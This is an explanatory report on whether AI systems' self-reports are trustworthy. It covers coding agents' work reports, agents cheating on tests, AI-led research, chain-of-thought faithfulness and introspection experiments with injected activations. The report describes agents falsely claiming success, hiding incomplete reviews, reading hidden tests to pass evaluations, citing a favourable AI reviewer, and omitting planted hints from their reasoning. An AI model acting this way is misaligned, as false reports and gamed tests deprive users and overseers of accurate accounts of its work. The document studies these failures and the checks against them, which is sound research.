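METR studied the speed directly and found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. This supports the view that Claude does a lot of useful work, but such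 a wide range is consistent with many values of the index. Outsiders also have to take much of METR's finding on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Research that its reviewers rejected

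An AI system can lead a project from start to finish and still produce poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

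Apart from one software bug that the researchers fixed, the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Work like this would probably count as AL4. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper received a 2 and the other paper a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and then presented the failures as findings. A run on the personas or tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had much the same problems.

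These grades are an imperfect standard. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Expert reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Still, most such disagreements would be expected near the borderline, and scores of 1 and 2 are well below it. The reviewers also reported high confidence.

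Each agent could send its draft to a second copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a review form. This reviewer accepted none of the drafts in fifteen rounds. The agents also used three outside AI reviewing tools. Two were critical, but the Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. An author who can choose among several reviewers will often find a favourable one.

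Kirgis and colleagues say the repeated rejections can't establish the AI reviewer's accuracy, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. If the AI reviewer rejects 98% of bad papers and 30% of good ones, a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 3.3 in favour of the paper being bad. If it rejects 90% of good papers, the ratio is only 1.1. Fifteen rounds on drafts of two bad papers can't distinguish these cases. Somebody would have to give the same reviewer papers that experts consider good, and could start with the two originals.

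The written comments were more useful than the verdicts. They included many of the objections that the human experts raised later, such as that the agent had hand-picked the character traits it studied. But the fatal flaws were listed among many minor ones, and the agents responded to all of them by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A human reader could have used the comments better, because a specific objection is easier to check than a score. Anyone who knows the field can look at the list of traits and see whether the choice was arbitrary, regardless of how reliable the reviewer has been.

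## Coding agents' reports on their own work

A coding agent is a language model that can read and change a project's files and run commands, often for hours without supervision. It then writes a report such as "The login bug is fixed and all tests pass." Anyone can rerun the tests to check whether they pass, but it may not be clear whether the bug is gone until a customer tries to log in. An agent can also estimate its chance of success before it starts or partway through, when a warning could still prevent wasted work.

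### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of large changes to real software projects. For each task, a second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it also saw the steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. It could read files but not run code. A change counted as successful if it passed the benchmark's tests.

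| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate, three quarters through | Average estimate, afterwards | AUROC, before | AUROC, three quarters through | AUROC, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The estimates made afterwards were far too high for all three models. The hard-easy effect predicts some of this overestimation, because the models failed most of the tasks. Rescaling cut GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but with an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled estimates are only slightly more informative than an estimate of 35% for every task.

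All three models' estimates had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than afterwards, even though the second copy could then see the finished change. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. With only 100 tasks, these differences are within the margin of error (the 0.62 could be anything from 0.50 to 0.75), so it is safer to conclude that none of the estimates was much better than chance.

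Estimates during the work were no more useful. Claude's confidence fell on 97% of tasks as the work went on, but it fell nearly as much on tasks that failed as on those that succeeded. A user who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have interrupted successful tasks as well as failed ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the working agent itself, after every step, how likely it was to succeed. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same kind. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, even on tasks they went on to fail, though their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing than after the first step.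 Claude's confidence moved in opposite directions in the two studies, perhaps because Kaddour's prompt told the second copy to look for signs of confusion.

Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of nine small coding contracts. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the models were capable of completing half of them. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective after its early failures and made a profit, although it got no better at ranking the contracts by how likely it was to succeed. Its estimates had been somewhat informative from the start, so it only needed a stricter cut-off for accepting contracts. A user with a record of an agent's past estimates and results can also set such a cut-off.

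Training can also improve a model's decision about whether to attempt a question. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question or pass it to a stronger system. They had each model try every training question five times to see which it could solve, then rewarded choices that matched the results. Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 score for these choices rose from 0.51 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 on science questions. Macro-F1 gives the two options equal weight, so a model that always chooses "solve" scores badly.

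The model kept its problem-solving ability under this method. When the researchers instead trained it to imitate the correct choices, its mathematics performance fell to 13% of the original level. They therefore retested each model's ability after training, since a model that has become worse at mathematics should pass on more questions. The study didn't cover coding, and its standard for mathematics was generous, counting a question as solvable if one attempt in five was right. "Solve" could therefore be the correct choice for a question the model usually gets wrong.

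### False claims in finished reports

Most users see a coding agent's written report, not a probability. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 435 such reports with the logs of what the agents had done, using SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and agents. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the log or went beyond what it supported. Some of the unsupported claims may still have been true.

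The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. More than two thirds overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. The tests and the health check were real, but they didn't support the agents' claims. Dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, though the median time was under six minutes.

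Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate reporting featured in 23% of these episodes, and that share has grown over time even as the episodes have become less common overall. The count excludes false reports that nobody noticed. Tang and colleagues also found that Claude models wrote about 95% of the SWE-chat responses for which the model is known, so the 37% figure is weak evidence about other companies' agents.

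*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared twelve models under controlled conditions. The agents had to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of proofs, and describe the scope of their review. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. They claimed a complete review in 409 of those 774 runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Every model gave a misleading report in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

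These counts limit how strong a claim of completeness can be as evidence. Agents read from every file in 366 runs. Even if they said so every time, at most 366 of 775 such claims were true, or 47%. The base rate was 32%, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.9. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had read from every file. The researchers made the file sets large and complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates should be lower on easier jobs.

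*Truthgate* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a pilot study in which Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, attempted 36 coding tasks that it could not complete as set. The model never hid a failure, though with so few runs the true rate of hidden failures could still be as high as about 8%. When the prompt included "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the model reported failure in all twelve runs. Without that sentence, it called the task done in four of twelve runs but still disclosed the problem. One possible reason for the contrast with the file reviews is that a failing test produces an error message and an unread file does not.

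### What a passing test leaves open

A test runs a program on particular inputs and compares the results with expected ones. If a function is supposed to sort any list but is tested on only one, a version that always returns that one list in sorted order will pass. Real test suites cover much more, but they still check only a sample of what the user wants.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four experienced developers reviewed 296 contributions by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. After allowing for inconsistency in the developers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed SWE-bench's tests. The news site The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. METR cautions that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments and improve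 the work.

Tests can also be too strict. They often come from the original developer's fix, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains, and may reject a different solution that works equally well. Some failures in Kaddour's study may therefore have been correct changes, which would mean the agents were somewhat less overconfident than the table suggests.

A bigger problem arises when an agent works to pass the tests rather than to make a correct change. If tests pass 95% of correct changes and 10% of wrong ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. But if the agent finds a way around the tests for a fifth of its wrong changes, the tests pass 28% of wrong changes and the ratio drops to 3.4.

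Coding agents often cheat knowingly, as far as their written reasoning shows. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents cheated on tasks where a test conflicted with the specification. In 97% of them, two AI judges agreed that the agent's reasoning showed it had recognised the conflict. Some models usually told the user about it and others did not, so disclosure by one model doesn't reliably predict disclosure by another.

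In June 2026, METR (2026) could not reliably measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, for example, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

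| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

Leaving the runs out gives such a wide interval because it removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes assumes that a passing score means the task was done properly. METR's usual rule comes closest to measuring what a user needs to know, since a program that only passes its tests is useless. But that estimate could be too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks without cheating, or too high if METR missed some of the cheating. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the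 post, and says the company's review did not change the conclusions.

### How rewards shape reports

Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and a grader scores each attempt. The agent then becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the grader sees only the report, a convincing false report scores as well as a true one.

Suppose the agent has failed a task. A false claim of success earns 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if the grader catches it, which happens with probability d. Admitting the failure earns h. Admission pays better on average only if

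h > 1 − d

A grader that catches 30% of false claims would have to reward an admitted failure with more than 0.7. Success would then earn less than 0.3 more, which leaves the agent little incentive to do the work. A grader that reads the log and catches 90% of false claims needs to reward an admitted failure with only a little over 0.1.

Two cases fit this account. Smyth and colleagues report that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that had rewarded attempts for appearing successful. Yang, He and colleagues mention a model that was trained to predict what a software environment would return and learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its accuracy did not.

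Smyth and colleagues also offer an explanation that does not require the grader to have been deceived. If the training tasks were so easy that the agent always did the work it reported, its reward never depended on whether it had done the work or only claimed to. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for agents that carried out tasks in business software and almost always reported success, whether or not the result was correct. Faulty code produces an error message, but a poor business decision usually does not, so an agent trained on code may treat a task as finished once the program runs. None of these studies tested its explanation by changing the training.

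After the problems with o3, OpenAI added impossible tasks to the training and rewarded models for honestly admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues still found misleading reports in 94% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models. Those reviews were long but possible, so the result suggests that honesty about impossible tasks does not carry over reliably to tedious ones. It does not show that the training failed on impossible tasks.

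### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI published a method that adds a separate reward for honesty and leaves the reward for the main task unchanged. The company called it a proof of concept, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025). The model does its task and answers as usual, then writes a confession that reports any broken rules, shortcuts or uncertainties. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* explains that an honest confession earns the honesty reward even if the main answer was deceptive.

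In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the method's developers compare it to an "anonymous tip line". Unlike a real offender, a model that confesses to misbehaviour keeps the reward for the misbehaviour. In the example above, a false claim still earns 1 − d on average, and confessing to it adds a second reward without affecting the first. The model then has no incentive to hide the failure in its confession, but it still has one in the main report, so a user who reads only the main report is no better off.

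A grader must also judge whether the confession is honest. This is fairly easy when the model names a specific lapse, because the grader can look for it, but a statement that there is nothing to confess is as hard to verify as the original report.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports OpenAI's tests of the method on a version of GPT-5. In a test of hallucination, meaning invented facts, the model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of cases, hallucinated without confessing in 2.9%, confessed without hallucinating in 11%, and did neither in the remaining 46.9%. It therefore confessed to 93% of its hallucinations and wrongly confessed in 19% of cases without a hallucination, a likelihood ratio of about 4.9. A confession raised the probability of a hallucination from 42% to 78%, and the absence of a confession lowered it to about 6%.

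VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* suggests using confessions to send doubtful outputs to a person for review. On this test, that would have meant reviewing half of all the answers, and about one in five of the flagged answers would have been a false alarm. VentureBeat adds that mistakes in confessions often occur when the instructions are ambiguous. A more basic limit is that a model can't confess to an error it hasn't recognised, such as mistaking a health check of the old version for a check of the new one.

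Later work has varied the design. OpenAI's method trains the same internal weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory make that work worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small add-on that is switched off during the main task and so cannot affect it. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) used only a prompt, which asked a model without such training for a separate record of its work along with its answer. The record mirrored the answer's prose, which may be because the model was not trained for honest reporting or because it wrote both texts in one go.

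### Checks that a user can run

| Check | Cost | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original tests | A little computer time | A false "all tests pass", or a pass that depended on edited tests | Faults outside the tests, and code written to fit them |
| Run hidden tests | Someone must write them and keep them from the agent | Code that fits only the visible tests | Requirements that nobody wrote a test for |
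| Compare the report with the log | A model's time, or much more of a person's | Work that the agent never did, or did in the wrong place | Faulty code that the report describes accurately |
| Ask a fresh model to review the change | $0.23 to $0.52 per change in Kaddour's study | Some mistakes in logic and missing cases | Many plausible-looking faults |

The easiest check is to rerun the tests, provided that the user first restores any test files the agent has changed. *Truthgate* did this outside the agent's reach and also recorded every change to a file. But in one version of the experiment, the record alone marked nine runs as false claims of success, even though the agent had said in all nine that it had edited a contradictory test. A user therefore needs both the record and the agent's report to tell whether the agent disclosed its edits or hid them.

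Hidden tests are worth the extra effort mainly when an agent has a strong incentive to pass the visible ones. They must be kept where the agent can't access them, as METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

None of these tests would have caught the agent that uploaded its work to the wrong repository, but someone reading the log could have. Yang, He and colleagues built FaithDetector, a tool that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and 2% of the faithful ones, a likelihood ratio of about 39. When the same model was given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 60% and 4%, a ratio of about 14. About a fifth of all the claims were unfaithful, compared with 3% of those that FaithDetector didn't flag and 10% of those that the model didn't flag with the simple request. The researchers decided which claims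 were unfaithful by reading the same logs, so these figures show how well the tool finds unsupported claims, not how well it finds software that doesn't work.

Models are much worse at judging whether a whole task succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five AI judges on records of customer-service agents and checked their verdicts against the final state of the company's database. No judge achieved an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple statistical model based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on unseen tasks, but it needed labelled examples from similar work. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also older than the model behind FaithDetector.

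A fresh reviewer can find a fault in an agent's work even when the agent's report doesn't misdescribe that work. In one of Kaddour's tasks, the agent had to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. An ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the identifier, and gave it 25%. The change did fail. Ordinary reviewers gave 72% of failed changes at least a 70% chance of being correct. Bug-hunting reviewers did so for 45%, but their reviews cost about twice as much. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad changes equally, so the model became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad changes, but the difference could be due to chance.

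In Advani's data, agents falsely claimed success far less often when the simulated customer could independently check whether their actions had worked. Only the telecom tasks allowed this check. Agents falsely claimed success in 3% of the telecom tasks they failed, compared with 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. Because only one group of tasks allowed the check, other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

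## Reports about a model's own reasoning and internal states

A reader can check a coding agent's report against a log of what the agent did, but there is usually no such log of a model's reasons. Suppose a bank's chatbot turns down a loan application and explains that the applicant's income is too low. The model might have approved someone with the same income but a different postcode. The explanation would then be a false account of the decision, even if the applicant's income is low.

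The bank could resubmit the application with only the postcode changed and compare the result with what the model said about its decision. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful self-description in general as this kind of agreement between what a model says about its behaviour and what it does. But the bank would have to suspect the postcode before it could run this test. Researchers avoid this problem by changing one thing themselves, confirming that it changed the model's behaviour, and checking whether the model's report mentions it.

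### Planted hints

In the usual test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a sentence saying that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the change. A chain of thought is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the answer, so in this case a faithful one would mention the professor. If it argues for C only from the facts of the question, it is unfaithful.

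Turpin and colleagues started this line of work in 2023. In one experiment, they made A the correct answer to every solved example in the prompt. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified the choice in their written reasoning without mentioning the pattern.

In 2025, Anthropic tested how often reasoning models acknowledged a hint they had used. *Lie to Me* (2026) quotes the result as 39% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The figure for Claude is probably an error, because Anthropic's announcement gave 25% for Claude and 39% for R1.

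At these rates, a reader learns little when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint. Suppose the model never claims to have used a hint that it ignored, and the reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a hint swayed the answer. If the model admits to using the hint, the reader can be certain that it did. If the model admits to 39% of the hints it uses, silence lowers the chance to 38%. If it admits to 25%, silence lowers the chance only to 43%.

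*Lie to Me* found much higher rates in its tests of reasoning models, but they depended on the grader. A Claude Sonnet model classified 69.7% of the chains of thought as faithful, while keyword matching combined with another language model classified 82.6% as faithful. In the example above, silence would lower the chance to 23% with the first rate and 15% with the second. The two graders' rates differed most, by 43 percentage points, when the hint was the user's opinion. One likely reason is that a sentence such as "The user thinks it's C, so let me check that" mentions the opinion without stating that it decided the answer.

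Both graders ranked the models in the same order, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the rates themselves. The study appeared in March 2026, so it doesn't cover models released later that year. It found that models acknowledged hints at different rates in their reasoning and in their final answers. A user who sees only the final answer therefore can't rely on a rate measured on the reasoning.

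Researchers also have to allow for answers that change by chance. If 300 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option, but 50 would have switched on a rerun without the hint, the hint caused 250 of the changes. If 100 chains of thought mention using the hint, correcting for chance raises the disclosure rate from 33% (100 of 300) to 40% (100 of 250).

A more basic limit is that the hint is in the prompt. Anyone who read the prompt could guess that the professor's opinion mattered, so a model can report this correctly without any access to its own workings. To test for that access, researchers have to plant something that isn't in the prompt.

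### Patterns added to a model's activations

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) describes a way to do this. Lindsey obtained a pattern for "bread" by recording a Claude model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model processed the question and answered, he added the pattern to its activations at one layer, one of the successive stages of its computation.

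A response counted as a success if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, the model could have succeeded by noticing in its own text that it was writing about bread for no reason and inferring the injection from that.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, a moderate-strength injection about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. It usually missed weaker patterns, and stronger ones dominated its response. For example, injecting "dust" made it report a faint speck of dust. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

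The measured likelihood ratio is infinite because there were no false alarms in 100 trials, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%, so the ratio is at least about 7. If half of all trials include an injection, a successful report raises the probability of an injection from 50% to at least 87%. Any other response lowers it only to about 44%.

The result depends heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only two of the 50 responses with an injection gave any sign of the concept.

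Two groups have since repeated the experiment on open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined smaller models, including Google's Gemma 3 27B, before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| Model and setting | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without injection | Likelihood ratio of "yes" |
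|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, injection explained | About 20% (with the right concept) | 0 of 100 | At least 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, "anything unusual?" | 42% | 20% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 235B, best layer | 54% | 0 of 30 | At least 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 32% | 0 of 50 | At least 5 |
| Gemma 3 27B before post-training | About 40% | 42% | About 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B with refusals suppressed | 64% | 7% | 9 |

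The rates for the best layers are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose those layers after seeing the results. At its worst layer, Qwen said yes in fewer than 4% of trials with an injection.

The last row comes from an experiment on why models miss so many injections. Post-training teaches chatbots to refuse some requests, and it may also teach them to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, its detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7%. This made a "no" much more informative. If the probability of an injection is 50% before the model answers, a "no" from the ordinary model lowers it to 47%, while a "no" from the altered model lowers it to 28%.

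### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that it can report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model says, now or later. They average this effect over a thousand varied texts:

J = average of ( change in final activations at this or a later position / change in activations at this layer )

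Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into words, gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say. The averaging removes effects that occur in only one context.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" appeared high on the list. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

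They then tested whether the lens patterns matter more for reports than the rest of a concept's representation. They split each concept's full activation pattern into a part built from 16 lens patterns and a remainder, and scaled both to the same size. The lens part made up only 6% to 7% of the original pattern's variance. Swapping in another concept's lens part put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when they also stopped the remainder from reactivating the lens patterns in later layers.

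Some of this is true by construction, as the paper acknowledges, because the lens selects patterns that make a model say certain words. The timing is better evidence. When the researchers injected the pattern for "lightning" while the model read a question about injected thoughts, the model said "lightning" only when it had to name the thought.

If models can report only a small part of what they compute, a report can describe that part accurately and still be wrong about what drives the model's behaviour. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discuss a swap that shows this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of comments that Anthropic invited. While Claude was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the lens pattern for Spanish with the one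 for French. Claude then said the passage was in French when asked its language, but still continued it in Spanish.

The lens can also reveal things that a model leaves out of its answer. When Claude received made-up search results, words such as "fake" and "fraud" appeared on the list even when the answer expressed no suspicion. Researchers can compare a self-report with this list. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he replicated the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to help suggest explanations of odd behaviour, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

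### When a self-report is evidence

A self-report is evidence about an internal state if the state helped to cause the report, the report would have been different if the state had been different, and the report is not merely what the training text would lead a model to say in that situation, whatever its state.

The injection and swap experiments meet the condition about causes, because when the researchers changed the state, the report changed too. Chains of thought that omit a hint fail this condition, because the hint affected the answer but not the explanation.

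A self-report should depend on the model's internal state, but one that does can still be false. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 called it an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before that word, the model said it had been intentional. The second answer depended on the internal state, but it was false because Lindsey had written the word both times.

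Many reports fail the second condition at least in part, because different states produce the same words. Lederman and Mahowald recorded 4,733 cases in which Qwen correctly reported an injected thought but named the wrong concept. In 75% of them, it named "apple". The injection caused these reports, but the model would have output "apple" for many other concepts too, so the word is poor evidence of what the researchers injected. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%.

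Even a model's "yes" when asked whether it detects an injection may not be specific to injections. Lindsey found that injected patterns did not make Claude say yes to unrelated questions, but Lederman and Mahowald tried questions closer to the original. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, in 29% of trials it said that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still detected real injections more often than this at the same setting, so a tendency to say yes explains some of its reports but not all.

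*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* offers further evidence against a simple bias towards yes. For 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, Gemma reported an injection both when the researchers pushed its activations from one concept towards the other and when they pushed them the opposite way. If injections worked by pushing the activations in a single "yes" direction, one of those pushes should have made the model say no. The researchers traced detection to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch off a default "no".

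A model that responds to any disturbance may confuse an injection with something else. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this with prompts such as "You are obsessed with X", which put the model in an unusual state without directly altering its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. They could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used because it was not available outside Anthropic.

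This changes the likelihood ratio, because the false-alarm rate of zero was measured on ordinary prompts. Suppose a tenth of conversations without an injection contained a prompt of this kind, and a model with Claude's 20% success rate wrongly reported an injection in half of those conversations. Its false-alarm rate would be 5%, and the ratio would fall to 4. The model's report would still be better evidence that something unusual was happening than that someone had changed its activations.

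The condition about training text is the hardest to test, because that text is full of people describing their thoughts, and a model can learn from it how to sound introspective. Dehaene and Naccache mention a case from Anthropic's earlier work in which a model said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, as school textbooks describe, but this account had little to do with how it had actually added them.

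Experimenters can control for imitation of training text by choosing at random which trials include an injected thought, since a model can't learn from its training text which trials those are. Imitation may still explain the details a model adds to a correct report. Claude described one injected thought as "a gentle intrusion", and Lindsey warns that such embellishments may be invented. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect injected thoughts about equally often whether or not there were any, which is what imitation alone might look like.

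Singh and colleagues mention another randomised test, in which Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features of a decision. The models then reported the weights accurately, but they may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing the decision as they made it.

Another safeguard is to compare the model with a predictor that uses only the input. In one study, models predicted which of two conflicting facts was stronger in their activations. For example, a model had learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt claimed it was Rome. Llama 3 70B chose correctly from three possible answers 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the model's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% of the time. Gemma 3 27B scored 48% and its classifier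 57%. The models' predictions therefore don't show that they have any access to their own activity.

Singh and colleagues also require a model to represent its own state as a state, not just react to it. They note that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a threshold, without monitoring anything in this stronger sense. Lindsey includes a similar requirement in his definition of introspection and says his experiments don't directly show that models meet it. The requirement matters for whether models introspect, but not for whether their reports are evidence, since a thermometer's readings are evidence even though it doesn't represent its own state.

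### Reports of feelings and experience

When Lindsey injected patterns for "shutdown" and "appreciation", Claude claimed to have emotional responses to them. He says his experiment can't establish whether anything in the model corresponded to those claims.

One common view is that such claims are imitation. People have written a great deal about their feelings, and a model trained to continue that text will produce similar sentences whether or not it feels anything. If it is equally likely to write "I find this moving" in both cases, the sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves. *The Inconsistency Critique* calls this a credibility trap, because whether a model claims experience, denies it or expresses uncertainty, its answer may be a product of that training.

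The paper nevertheless objects to dismissing these reports as a class. It distinguishes four kinds of statement that models make about themselves:

- reports of uncertainty or limits, such as "I'm not sure about this"
- reports of preference, such as "I would rather not write that"
- reports with an emotional tone, such as "I find this problem interesting"
- claims that there is something it is like to be the model

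People treat a model's reports of uncertainty as useful data and its claims of experience as noise. The paper argues that this distinction is suspiciously convenient, because claims of experience could create moral obligations towards the model. It compares the dismissal to prejudice against human speakers. It argues that people reject the claims because of the kind of speaker making them, then design and interpret their research accordingly and cite the results as support. It argues that the claims should be assessed by the same procedures as other testimony, not that anyone should believe them.

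A better reason for the boundary than convenience is that researchers have compared thousands of stated confidences with answer keys, while nobody has an answer key for experience. The same procedure therefore leads to different results for the two kinds of report, because only reports of confidence have a track record. The paper accepts that this asymmetry is real but considers it less decisive than it looks.

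The charge of inconsistency is stronger against people who dismiss a model's claim to have feelings but quote its denial as proof that it has none. If training explains the claim, it can explain the denial just as well. In the experiment on Gemma's refusals, the ordinary model often denied injected thoughts that the altered model reported, which is a reason to be cautious about denials. But those thoughts were patterns that researchers had added, so the result doesn't show that any denial of feelings is false.

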